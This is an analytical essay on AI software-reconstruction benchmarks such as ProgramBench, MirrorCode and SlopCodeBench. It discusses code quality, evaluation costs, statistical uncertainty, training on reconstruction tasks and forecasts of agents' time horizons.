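The differences are some evidence against word-for-word copying, since a copied program would presumably keep more of the original's structure. They are less clearly a sign of poor quality. Short code isn't necessarily a fault, and a program of about 1,000 lines can be readable in three files. Python also tends to need fewer lines than C or Rust for the same job, and the original may contain code for other operating systems or for features the tests don't cover. But some of the rebuilt programs are shorter because they are incomplete, and a program could fail a quarter of its tests and still be in the comparison.

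The way some models work is more worrying. GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all of its code in a single edit, and in 39.5% of runs it never changed a file after creating it. A human programmer usually reorganises a program several times while learning what it has to do. But the number of edits doesn't show whether the final code is good. A better test is whether somebody can use the code and add to it.

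### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

METR's 2025 study, an early example of such a test, gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent passed the developers' hidden tests 38% of the time, but METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the submissions and found none that the projects could have accepted without further work.

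Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, and the agent's work on those four was useful but unfinished. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't do its main job correctly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task.

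The study was small, and the reviewers weren't the projects' own maintainers (the people who decide which changes to accept). METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) improves on both points. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether each change came from a person or a model. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust for how strict and inconsistent the reviewers were. For example, if they approved 34% of a model's changes, the model's adjusted score was 50%.

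After the adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, but others broke other parts of the project or didn't fix the reported problem. METR cautions that the rejection rate isn't necessarily a limit on what the models can do, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may well do better.

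These results don't carry over directly to reconstruction. An agent that rebuilds jq from scratch has no existing project to break and no house style to follow. But nobody has reviewed its code, so faults may go unnoticed until somebody tries to add a feature.

### What happens when the requirements change

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this by making agents extend their own programs. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. At later checkpoints, the agent must add support for JavaScript and C++, then searches for patterns in the code's structure, then automatic corrections, and finally support for three more languages. An agent that built the first version around Python alone has to rewrite much of it.

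At each checkpoint the agent gets the new requirements and its existing code, but no record of its earlier conversations. It never sees the tests. The agent solves a checkpoint only if its program passes all the new tests and all those from earlier checkpoints.

None of the 15 models in the paper solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 14.8% of the checkpoints. This strict score exaggerates how often the model fails, because one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. It passed all the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints, and the tests of the main features at 66.8%.

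Orlanski and colleagues also measure two aspects of code quality. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns. *Erosion* is the extent to which a program's complexity is concentrated in a few complicated functions. They calculate a "mass" for each function:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, so it rises with every `if` and loop. A function's mass is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, which has a mass of 16 × 10 = 160. It also has ten small functions with a complexity of 2 and 16 lines each, so each has a mass of 2 × 4 = 8. The total mass is 240, and the erosion is 160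 ÷ 240, or 0.67.

Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Opus 4.7 kept adding options to a program's main function until the function had grown from 38 lines to 240. The agent wrote almost the same code for each of seven options instead of writing one helper function for all of them.

Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 Python projects on GitHub and found that it had twice the erosion and 2.3 times the verbosity. They also report that erosion grows five times as fast in agents' code. That comparison is less convincing, because each checkpoint adds major features to a young program, while the human figures come from random commits from a project's history, many of them presumably small.

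Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, has results for newer models. Here are some of them, together with figures from the paper:

| Code written by | Checkpoints solved | Main features work | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid bad habits | 9.2% | 63.3% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
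| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium effort | 15.3% | 67.9% | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| People (473 projects) | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

GPT-6 Astra solves only three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5. Its verbosity is below the human average, which would be a real improvement, but the two figures may not be comparable because the leaderboard lists more wasteful patterns than the paper does.

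The results don't show that erosion makes the agents fail. GPT-6 Sol has the highest erosion on the leaderboard and the second-highest score. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid, its erosion fell by more than half, but it solved fewer checkpoints. The instructions mostly improved the starting point, and the code usually still got worse with each change, though GPT-5.4's code improved. Poor structure may cause harm only after more checkpoints than the three to eight in each problem, or it may cause more trouble for people than for agents.

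A reconstruction benchmark could directly test how easy rebuilt code is to change, because many reference programs have had several releases. After one agent rebuilds a release of jq, a second agent could get the rebuilt code, along with the manual and a working copy of the next release, and try to update the code to match. A third agent could do the same job starting from jq's real source code. If the third agent did much better, the rebuilt code would be harder to change than the original, however many tests it had passed.

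## What a run costs

The cost of each run limits how many programs a benchmark can include and how long each agent can keep working. Having two more agents update each rebuilt program, such as jq, to see how easy its code is to change would add two long runs per program. Building the benchmark also costs money, and the results can take weeks.

### ProgramBench: $6 to $5,400 per model

AI companies charge for every token that a model reads or writes. Yang and colleagues give the average cost per task for each of the nine models they tested on ProgramBench, and multiplying it by 200 gives the cost of a full run:

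| Model | Steps per task | Cost per task | Cost of 200 tasks | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 475 | $27.09 | $5,418 | 48.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 260 | $11.38 | $2,276 | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93 | $3.81 | $762 | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | $1.51 | $302 | 36.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 124 | $0.80 | $160 | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89 | $0.33 | $66 | 32.4% |
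| GPT-5.4 | 16 | $0.33 | $66 | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18 | $0.04 | $8 | 16.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 | $0.03 | $6 | 15.9% |

Running all nine models once costs about $9,100, and Sonnet 4.6 accounts for 60% of that. Sonnet's run costs seven times as much as Opus 4.7's and scores slightly lower, even though Anthropic charges less per token for Sonnet.

The main reason is the number of steps. A model has no memory between steps, so the harness sends it the whole conversation again each time. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step and 200,000 at the hundredth, for a total of about 10 million over 100 steps. Over 200 steps it reads about 40 million, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the number of tokens read. With *prompt caching*, AI companies charge less for text that the model has already processed. The figures in the table include this discount,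 and a step still cost about 6 cents with Sonnet 4.6 and 4 cents with Opus 4.7.

These charges apparently cover only the model. Each agent also had a container with 20 processor cores and 60 gigabytes of memory. If a machine like that rents for $1 an hour, using it for the full six hours adds $6, which is more than Opus 4.7's average bill.

An outsider can still try the benchmark cheaply. *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* (nickcheng0921, 2026) describes 14 runs with DeepSeek's V4 Flash that cost about $4 in total, or 29 cents each. The runs covered three programs on which most models had done well, including Doxygen. Although Yang and colleagues' formula rates Doxygen as hard, models probably did well on it because its tests reach only 13% of its code.

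### MirrorCode: $251 for gotree, $2,600 for a larger program

Epoch AI points out that many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, even when the task would take a person weeks. It allows far more on MirrorCode. Claude Opus 4.7's near-perfect copy of gotree took 14 hours and cost $251. One attempt at a much larger task ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

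Epoch AI believes that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree. At $100 an hour and 40 hours a week, that would cost between $8,000 and $68,000, so Opus 4.7 was at least 30 times cheaper. But Adamczewski, MirrorCode's main developer, said in a podcast recorded before the release that his time estimates for its tasks were guesses and that he had no data on how long people take.

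On MirrorCode's leaderboard, a model attempts each of the 30 tasks (15 programs in two languages) three times. Here is what those 90 runs might cost:

| Assumption | Cost of 90 runs |
|---|---|
| Every run costs as much as gotree ($251) | about $23,000 |
| 60 runs cost $251 and 30 cost $2,600 | about $93,000 |
| Every run costs $2,600 | $234,000 |

This is only an illustration based on two known prices. Neither the MirrorCode page nor the leaderboard gives the actual bill, though Epoch AI acknowledges a grant from METR. The 19-day run also exceeded the leaderboard's limit of seven days per attempt. Seven days at that run's hourly cost would come to about $960. The gotree run cost three times as much per hour, or about $3,000 for seven days. So $2,600 is a believable price for a long attempt, but probably too high as an average.

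The cost of testing a new model is hard to predict from the cost of testing the last one. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, GPT-5.5 costs three times as much as GPT-5 on the same MirrorCode tasks, while Opus 4.7 costs a third as much as Opus 4.1. A year's budget for testing every new model needs a generous margin.

### How long the results take

Testers can shorten the wait by running many tasks at once. A ProgramBench task can take up to six hours, so 200 of them could take 50 days one after another but only six hours if they all ran at once. With the containers that Yang and colleagues used, running them all at once would require 4,000 processor cores and 12 terabytes of memory.

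Adding machines doesn't shorten an attempt that takes one agent 19 days, because each step depends on the one before. Epoch AI's seven-day limit caps the wait, but it can also make a slow model fail a task it would eventually have solved. Two models that need the same number of steps can then get different scores because one company's servers respond faster.

Mistakes also waste more time when a run is long. If the testers find on day six that a tool in the harness was broken, they have to start again. It makes sense to try the whole setup on a small program like `cal` first, even though the result adds nothing to the score.

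### When a low score measures the budget

Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree almost perfectly but didn't fully resolve any of the 200 programs in ProgramBench. Spending might explain some of the difference. Opus 4.7 used $251 on gotree, 66 times its average of $3.81 per ProgramBench task. Size doesn't explain it, since gotree is nearly twice as long as the median ProgramBench program.

Yang and colleagues set no cost limit on ProgramBench, and Opus 4.7 used an average of 93 of the 1,000 steps allowed before submitting its program. On MirrorCode, it had visible tests to check its work against, which ProgramBench doesn't provide. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because the programs differ and Epoch AI asks for high reasoning effort, while Yang and colleagues used each company's default settings. But it is a good reason not to treat ProgramBench's launch scores as the most these models could do.

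GPT-5.4 stopped even earlier, after an average of 16 steps and 33 cents. Yang and colleagues think a typical ProgramBench task could take a person or a team days, and perhaps weeks or months. A programmer who handed in a copy of FFmpeg after 16 commands would not have shown what they could do in a month. GPT-5.4's score is a useful measure of what a customer gets by giving it this task and accepting its first answer, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model could do if something made it continue.

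Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits didn't hold the models back, since agents chose to submit in 98.1% of runs. That seems right for seven of the nine models, but Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 29 of its 200 tasks and Sonnet 4.6 on five. Opus 4.6 still had the highest average share of tests passed, and might have had a clearer lead with more time.

A longer time limit could help Opus 4.6, which ran out of time, but not GPT-5.4, which stopped well before the existing limit. The harness would have to send GPT-5.4 back to work after it submits. Carlini's C compiler project did this with an endless loop and cost nearly $20,000. A benchmark could use a similar loop that ends when the agent has spent a fixed budget or made no changes for several sessions in a row.

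Yang and colleagues also compared cost with score across 1,788 runs and found a correlation of only 0.21, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in cost therefore account for about 4% of the variation in scores (0.21 squared). The correlation between steps and score was 0.27. The researchers attribute both weak correlations mostly to differences between models, since stronger models tend to take more steps.

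This is good evidence that an expensive run doesn't guarantee a good program, but it doesn't show whether a larger budget would help. Agents probably spend longer on difficult programs and still do badly on them, which would hide any benefit from the extra work. Suppose an agent spends $2 on `cal` and passes every test, then spends $20 on FFmpeg and passes 10%. The more expensive run scored lower, but the agent might have passed only 3% of FFmpeg's tests if it had stopped at $2. To measure the effect of the budget, testers have to vary it for the same model on the same program.

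Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before each answer, and reasoning costs money because the model writes it out as tokens. On ProgramBench, GPT-5.5 solved its first task at both the high and extra-high settings. Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, notes in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that the model wrote the program in C at one setting and in Python at the other. SuanNi reports in *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark* that cheaper settings still fell short. So the same model can score zero or above zero on the benchmark's main measure depending on its effort setting, which a results table might not mention.

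One task out of 200 is weak evidence, though, and the agent may have been lucky. The share of almost resolved tasks would be a better guide. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists GPT-5.5 at 13.5%, or 27 tasks, with extra-high effort. GPT-5.4 had none in the original experiments, but it was an older model running at its default setting, so we can't tell from these two figures how much of the improvement came from the new model and how much from the extra reasoning. Testing GPT-5.4 at extra-high effort would help to separate them.

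The most useful result would be a curve of score against budget. Testers could run one model on the same 20 programs with budgets of $4, $40 and $400 per program, which would cost at most $8,880. If the score levels off after $40, more money is unlikely to help much, at least with that harness. If it is still rising at $400, the score partly reflects how much the testers were willing to spend.

Adamczewski said in the podcast that the best models hadn't completed MirrorCode's hardest tasks with up to about a billion tokens per run. His best guess was that more tokens would be enough, but he was very uncertain. In its paper, Epoch AI allowed a billion tokens and no time limit for each attempt on a small or medium program. The leaderboard has different limits, so Epoch AI warns readers not to compare its scores directly with the paper's.

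### Fifteen expensive programs or 200 cheap ones

With a fixed amount of money, a designer can test a few programs thoroughly or many programs briefly. Using fewer programs makes the score less precise, because it depends more on which ones the designer chose.

The usual measure of this uncertainty is the *standard error*, which estimates how far a score would typically move if the designer had picked a different set of similar programs. If a model solves a fraction *p* of *n* programs, and each program counts as either solved or not, the formula is:

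standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For a model that solves half of 15 programs, the standard error is √(0.25 ÷ 15) = 0.129, or about 13 percentage points. The true success rate usually lies within two standard errors of the score, which here is a range of about 24% to 76%. With 200 programs, the standard error is 3.5 points and the range is 43% to 57%.

| Programs | Standard error at a 50% score | Cost of one attempt at each, at gotree's price |
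|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13 points | $3,765 |
| 25 | 10 points | $6,275 |
| 60 | 6.5 points | $15,060 |
| 200 | 3.5 points | $50,200 |

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of programs, so halving it takes four times as many. ProgramBench's 200 programs are affordable because its agents usually stop after spending a few dollars on each.

The Decoder reported that in MirrorCode's first results, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of 25 programs and GPT-5.5 solved 44%, a gap equivalent to three programs. Both models attempted the same programs, so it's fairer to compare them on the programs where their results differed than to treat the scores as separate samples. The evidence for Opus 4.7 would be strongest if it had solved everything GPT-5.5 did plus three more. Even then, if the models were equally good and each was equally likely to be the one that solved each of those three programs, the same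 model would win all three a quarter of the time. The real scores combine several attempts and languages, so they contain more information than this, but the ranking is still far from certain.

Repeated attempts remove only some of the uncertainty. On MirrorCode's leaderboard, each of the 15 programs gets six attempts, three in each language. If the agent has a 50% chance of solving any program on any attempt, the 90 attempts are independent and the standard error falls to about 5 points. If the agent instead always solves some programs and never solves the others, repeated attempts add no information and the standard error stays at 13 points. Real models are presumably somewhere between these extremes.

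For the same number of runs, a designer could have an agent attempt 90 programs once each, for a standard error of about 5 points in both cases. The designer would lose the comparison between Go and Ada and have to prepare 75 more programs. That is probably a good trade for ranking models, but repeated attempts are more useful for finding out how reliably a model can rebuild one large program.

The formula fails when a model solves nothing, because it gives a standard error of zero. It is better to work out how high the true success rate could be before a complete failure would be surprising. If a model fails all 200 programs in ProgramBench, its success rate on similar programs is probably below 1.5%, since at any higher rate it would solve at least one of the 200 more than 95% of the time. If it fails all 15 programs in a set the size of MirrorCode's, the rate could still be as high as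 18%. Zero on ProgramBench is therefore much stronger evidence of a low success rate, at least for what the agent does before it chooses to stop.

Neither benchmark's designers chose programs at random from a larger collection, although the calculations above treat the programs as a random sample. The standard errors therefore don't account for any bias in the selection, such as a preference for command-line tools.

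### Whether the benchmarks are worth building

Epoch AI's podcast also discussed the cost of building benchmarks. The host expected some AI safety researchers to worry about whether anyone can keep paying for new benchmarks if a good one costs millions of dollars and models reach the top of it within a year or two.

Adamczewski agreed that costs are rising, because harder tasks take more work to prepare, but he thinks the benefits may rise just as fast. Knowing what AI systems can do matters more as they become more powerful, and if every other benchmark were saturated, the one team with a working one would have something extremely valuable. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, suggested comparing the cost with AI companies' revenue, which is also growing.

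These are good arguments that the benchmarks are worth the money, but they don't show that anyone will pay for them. Whoever builds a benchmark bears its full cost, even though anyone can use the published scores. AI companies could easily afford a few million dollars, but they would be funding tests of their own products.

Burnham also thinks benchmarks become obsolete more slowly than this worry implies. His example is GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from the end of 2023. It was expensive because several experts reviewed every question, but in his view models didn't saturate it until the winter of 2025. He added that even a benchmark saturated on release day is useful, since it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. It can do that only once, though, so a sponsor who wants to compare next year's models would still need another benchmark.

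The host then raised the time it takes to build a benchmark. If the work lasts six months, models may catch up before it is finished, as they did with many of MirrorCode's early tasks. Adamczewski replied that some of the work can happen in parallel, and he thought that three engineers instead of essentially one would have made MirrorCode much faster to build. He said AI also helps, and guessed that it doubled his speed, but noted that METR's research has found people to be bad at estimating this.

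If he is right, the time saved would keep benchmarks useful for longer. Suppose models will master a set of tasks 12 months after work on the benchmark begins. Cutting the building time from six months to three extends the benchmark's useful life from six months to nine. But AI doesn't speed up every part of the work equally. Burnham said that the slow part of building Epoch AI's benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems is thinking of suitable problems, and that AI systems aren't very good at that.

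Reconstruction benchmarks are in a better position, because the ideas already exist as published programs. Yang and colleagues let the preparing agent spend at most $3 on each of three jobs: compiling the program, writing the tests and removing the source code. That limits the model charges to $9 per program, or $1,800 for all 200, which is a third of what one full run of Sonnet 4.6 costs. The limit excludes the researchers' own time and the early versions they threw away, both of which must have cost far more.

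To avoid wasted work, Burnham advises designers to try one example of the task on a current AI system and see how far it gets before building anything. This trial takes an afternoon for a bug fix or a small utility, but it could take 19 days and cost $2,600 for a program near the top of MirrorCode's range.

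## How fast scores rise, and why

A designer can test in an afternoon whether current models already manage a task, but also needs to know how long the task will stay difficult. ProgramBench and MirrorCode appeared only in 2026. Scores on both have risen since then, though some of the increase comes from different settings rather than better models.

### The scores so far

Yang and colleagues published ProgramBench on 6 May. None of the nine models they tested fully resolved a program, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, almost resolved 3.0% of the programs. By 12 May Lieret had announced that GPT-5.5 solved a task, and a day later Doroshenko listed the same model at 13.5% almost resolved. The higher score comes from a different company's model running at its highest effort setting, not from a week's progress.

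Vals AI, a company that runs its own evaluations, has since tested newer models. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists a score of 2.00%, plus or minus 0.99, which appears to be the fully resolved score on ProgramBench. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists 7.00%, plus or minus 1.81, for that model's successor. The margins are consistent with this reading, because they almost exactly match the standard errors for solving 4 and 14 programs out of 200. Fable 5.1 ranked third of 66 models.

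Anthropic's safeguards sent some requests for Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, reports that this happened 100% of the time on ProgramBench, probably because working out what a compiled program does looks a lot like reverse engineering. If it also happened in Vals AI's test, the 2% score listed for Fable 5 is really a score for Opus 4.8.

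Epoch AI found that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% on MirrorCode, according to Clark's newsletter on AI research, *Import AI* (issue 466). Those models could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the first published results, according to The Decoder.

| Date | Benchmark and measure | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2026 | ProgramBench, almost resolved | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0% |
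| 13 May 2026 | ProgramBench, almost resolved | GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 13.5% |
| 6 May 2026 | ProgramBench, fully resolved | All nine models at launch | 0% |
| 13 May 2026 | ProgramBench, fully resolved | GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 0.5% |
| June 2026 | ProgramBench, fully resolved (apparently; Vals AI's run) | Claude Fable 5, possibly Opus 4.8 | 2.0% |
| September 2026 | ProgramBench, fully resolved (apparently; Vals AI's run) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.0% |
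| Mid-2025 models | MirrorCode, programs solved | Leading models of the time | About 30% |
| Mid-2026 | MirrorCode, programs solved | Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% |

Scores on Epoch AI's current leaderboard can't be compared directly with the earlier MirrorCode scores, because the leaderboard leaves out the small programs, which lowers scores, and allows more tokens, which probably raises them.

ProgramBench was still far from saturation on its strict measure in September. MirrorCode was closer, although its designers had meant it to be very hard. According to Clark, 17 of its 25 programs had at least one run with a perfect score, and the best run on each of four more passed over 99% of the tests.

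### Exact feedback lets an agent correct its mistakes

An agent rebuilding `cal` can run its version and the original with the same input, and any difference is a mistake to fix. If it keeps finding and fixing these mistakes, it doesn't have to write correct code the first time.

Suppose a program has 100 parts, and an agent has a 95% chance of getting each part right. After one pass, the chance that the whole program is right is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. Now suppose the agent can find out which parts are wrong and try those again, with the same 95% chance each time. These are the chances that every part is right after each pass:

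| Passes | Program with 100 parts | Program with 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 2 | 78% | 8% |
| 3 | 99% | 88% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 99% |

With feedback, a program ten times as large needs only about one more pass, although each pass takes longer. Without feedback, the agent would need to be about ten times less likely to make a mistake in each part. Feedback is probably the main reason large programs have turned out to be easier than their size suggests.

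The calculation assumes that the feedback finds every mistake and that fixing one part never breaks another, and neither is quite true. Towards the end of Carlini's compiler project, fixes kept breaking features that had worked, and further passes no longer helped.

An experiment with ProgramBench gives better evidence because it varied the number of passes. *ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harness called Program-Agent that splits the work between two roles. An analyst explores the original program and writes down how it behaves, and an implementer writes the code from those notes without access to the original. The analyst then runs both programs and sends back a list of the differences. Neither role sees the hidden tests, so all the feedback comes from comparing the two programs.

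A version of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, passed 43.5% of the tests on average with one round of coding, 54.1% with three rounds and 56.3% with five. The same model passed 42.8% in Claude Code, an ordinary harness, so dividing the work into separate roles made almost no difference until the implementer got corrections.

Some of the improvement may come from the extra work itself rather than from the list of differences the model is given. A fixed number of rounds also stops a model from submitting its program too early, which was GPT-5.4's problem. Yang, Bao and colleagues could have measured the list's effect separately by sending the model back to work the same number of times without it.

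The harness also helped a stronger model much less. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 scored 57.7% in Claude Code and 59.0% in Program-Agent. The model may already have been comparing its program with the original, so requiring the comparison added little. If so, a good harness mostly makes models do what newer ones will do without it.

### Most failures can be fixed separately

Feedback is more useful when each failure points to a small job. One ProgramBench task is gdal, a command-line tool for maps and satellite images. According to Factory's *What it takes for coding agents to complete large software tasks*, the project behind it dates from 1998 and reads more than 200 file formats. That takes a lot of code, but an agent fixing one image format can usually ignore the others.

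Agents can work on gotree's 40 or so commands separately, and they could divide the work on Carlini's compiler in the same way while hundreds of its tests were failing. His sixteen agents stalled on compiling the Linux kernel, which was effectively one task, until the GCC method split it into separate failures. The model hadn't changed, so this is unusually direct evidence that dividing the work matters.

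Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* makes the opposite argument about large projects in general. A programmer who finishes one piece of a project also learns something about the rest, and enough small lessons can lead to a new approach to the whole. Those lessons are lost if a separate agent does each piece and then loses its memory.

This describes designing something new better than it describes reconstruction. Two programmers inventing a calendar program have to agree on how to print a month, and one may discover halfway through that the other's format won't work. Two agents rebuilding `cal` don't need to discuss it, because each can run the original and copy what it prints. The original's developers have already worked out most of how the program should behave. The agents still have to decide how to organise the code, but the tests don't measure that.

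### Test tasks and training tasks come from the same pipeline

ProgramBench pointed out in May that its method could also produce training data. Its tests can score a model's practice attempts as easily as its final ones.

Yang, Bao and colleagues have now done this on a large scale. They collected 30,459 candidate projects from GitHub, leaving out any that existing benchmarks use. DeepSeek's model compiled the programs and wrote tests for them, which then went through automatic checks much like ProgramBench's. This gave 1,648 practice programs, about eight times as many as ProgramBench has, with 665,512 tests. The work used 137 billion tokens, or about 83 million per program.

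They then had the DeepSeek model attempt the practice tasks, kept the attempts that passed enough tests, and trained Qwen on the records. This is the effect on Qwen's ProgramBench scores, with DeepSeek for comparison:

| Model in Claude Code | Average share of tests passed | Almost resolved | Fully resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, before training | 34.9% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after training | 42.8% | 1.5% | 0% |
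| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 57.7% | 4.5% | 0% |

Training raised the share of tests passed by eight percentage points, even though none of the practice programs came from ProgramBench. The number of almost resolved programs fell from seven to three, though a drop that small could be chance. The training seems to have improved poor attempts, but the results don't show that it helps a model finish a program.

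It's also unclear what Qwen learned from being trained to imitate DeepSeek, a stronger model. The training closed about a third of the gap between them, but imitating DeepSeek's work on some other kind of programming might have helped just as much. A company with the best model has no stronger model to imitate, so it would have to train directly on the test results.

ProgramGym appeared in October, too late to have affected any of the scores in the table of score histories. But it mentions an earlier training set called MindForge, which covers command-line programs, and AI companies could have built their own privately. Training on reconstruction tasks is therefore a plausible cause of the rise and a likely cause of future rises. Nobody outside the companies knows how much it has contributed so far.

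This kind of training would also change what a score means. A model that has rebuilt 1,648 programs for practice may have learned habits that help with any software, or it may have learned which options test writers usually try. Testers could check which by giving the model a different kind of job, such as adding a feature to an existing program.

### Models have improved in general

The best evidence for general progress is that older models do worse on the same tasks. On MirrorCode, scores rose from about 30% to 56% between two generations of models tested on the same programs. Carlini saw a similar change when he gave his compiler project to successive Claude models, though he didn't keep the conditions the same.

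Smaller models have caught up quickly too. In Yang, Bao and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 passes more of the ProgramBench tests than Opus 4.7, which led on almost resolved programs in May. However, the harnesses differ, so this isn't a fair comparison.

General progress can explain only part of the rise, because it doesn't raise all programming scores equally. On SlopCodeBench, agents extend their own programs without visible tests or a working copy of the finished program to consult. GPT-6 Astra scored only slightly higher there than the older GPT-5.5.

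### Greenblatt's argument about tasks that are easy to check

Researchers often measure progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours.

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt argued in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that an AI's 50% time horizon depends enormously on the type of task. For software tasks that are cheap and easy to check and don't need new ideas, he thought the horizon was about 20 times as long as on METR's standard set of tasks, and that over 100 times was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of four. If time horizons double every four months,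 a factor of 20 is a lead of about 17 months.

He estimated that on 1 March the best public models had a time horizon between a month and several years on these tasks. The estimate assumed a good harness and a budget similar to what a person would cost.

Greenblatt's explanation is that easy checking helps in two ways. AI companies can train models on such tasks because a program can mark the attempts. An agent can also write its own tests as it works and keep improving its program until they pass, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. He thinks the second effect is larger. In his view, performance drops a lot when the developers can check the result but the agent can't, and the further drop when the result is hard for anyone to check is much smaller.

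He also tried it himself, giving agents two projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years of work. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth. One of their programs matched or beat a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features, and the code was poor. He spent an hour or two writing instructions and sometimes had to tell the agents to keep going. He doesn't name the projects, so others can't check how good the results were.

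A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, wrote that AI systems do well on such tasks partly because the tasks are easy to divide and delegate. For the longest tasks, the commenter thinks this matters more than training. The commenter wouldn't expect AI systems to be nearly as impressive on a job that a huge team of people couldn't do if each of them knew very little about the whole project.

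The two explanations are hard to separate because a failing test both shows the agent that something is wrong and gives it one small thing to fix. Carlini's trouble with the kernel supports the commenter's view. His agents could check whether a kernel worked, but they made little progress until they could also tell which files were at fault.

MirrorCode's hardest programs give mixed evidence. One is a subset of giac, a mathematics package, where a single algorithm can be difficult and can't be divided among many programmers. Greenblatt also says that algorithm-heavy software is harder to build bit by bit, so both sides would expect agents to struggle with giac. But Clark reports that agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and reformats Python code. Ruff has hundreds of separate rules, so it should be easy to divide, but it may have too many small details for any agent to get them all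 right.

Better evidence would come from tasks that are easy to check but hard to divide, such as writing one very fast sorting function or finding a short solution to a puzzle. Easy checking would be the main cause if agents were as far ahead on those tasks as on reconstruction; otherwise, the commenter would be right.

Greenblatt predicted a 50% time horizon of years to decades on these tasks at the end of 2026. He expected the 90% time horizon to be far shorter, probably hours or days. The year isn't over, but some results can already be compared with his predictions.

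Opus 4.7 solved 56% of MirrorCode's programs, so its 50% time horizon was probably close to the length of a typical MirrorCode task. Epoch AI's guesses, which aren't based on timing people, put that length at weeks or a few months. If the horizon was three months in June, reaching two years by December would take three doublings in six months, or one every two months. That is faster than the doubling every 3.5 months that Greenblatt gives for METR's tasks in 2025, although he expects progress on these tasks to speed up.

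The ProgramBench results are further from the forecast. Yang and colleagues thought typical tasks might take days, weeks or months, and Fable 5.1 apparently solved 7% of the tasks in September. A model with a time horizon of several years should do much better than that, unless most of its success doesn't count under the strict scoring. Greenblatt doesn't say how many bugs a successful program may have, and human programmers don't write bug-free software either.

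The forecast looks too high by these two benchmarks, but they are a limited test of it. MirrorCode has hardly any tasks that would take a person years. Greenblatt's forecast also assumes that an agent can spend about as much as a human would cost, while Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree for a small fraction of that. The second half of his forecast seems more likely to hold, since even in MirrorCode's first results agents rebuilt some large programs perfectly and never fully rebuilt others. But he had early results from METR and Epoch AI when he wrote the post, so MirrorCode doesn't independently confirm his general view.

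### Whether larger programs would help

If models have become too good at rebuilding programs of 10,000 lines, an obvious remedy is to choose programs of 100,000 lines. METR's method gives a rough estimate of how much time this would buy. METR fits a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% for short tasks to near 0% for long ones:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(*h* ÷ *t*)))

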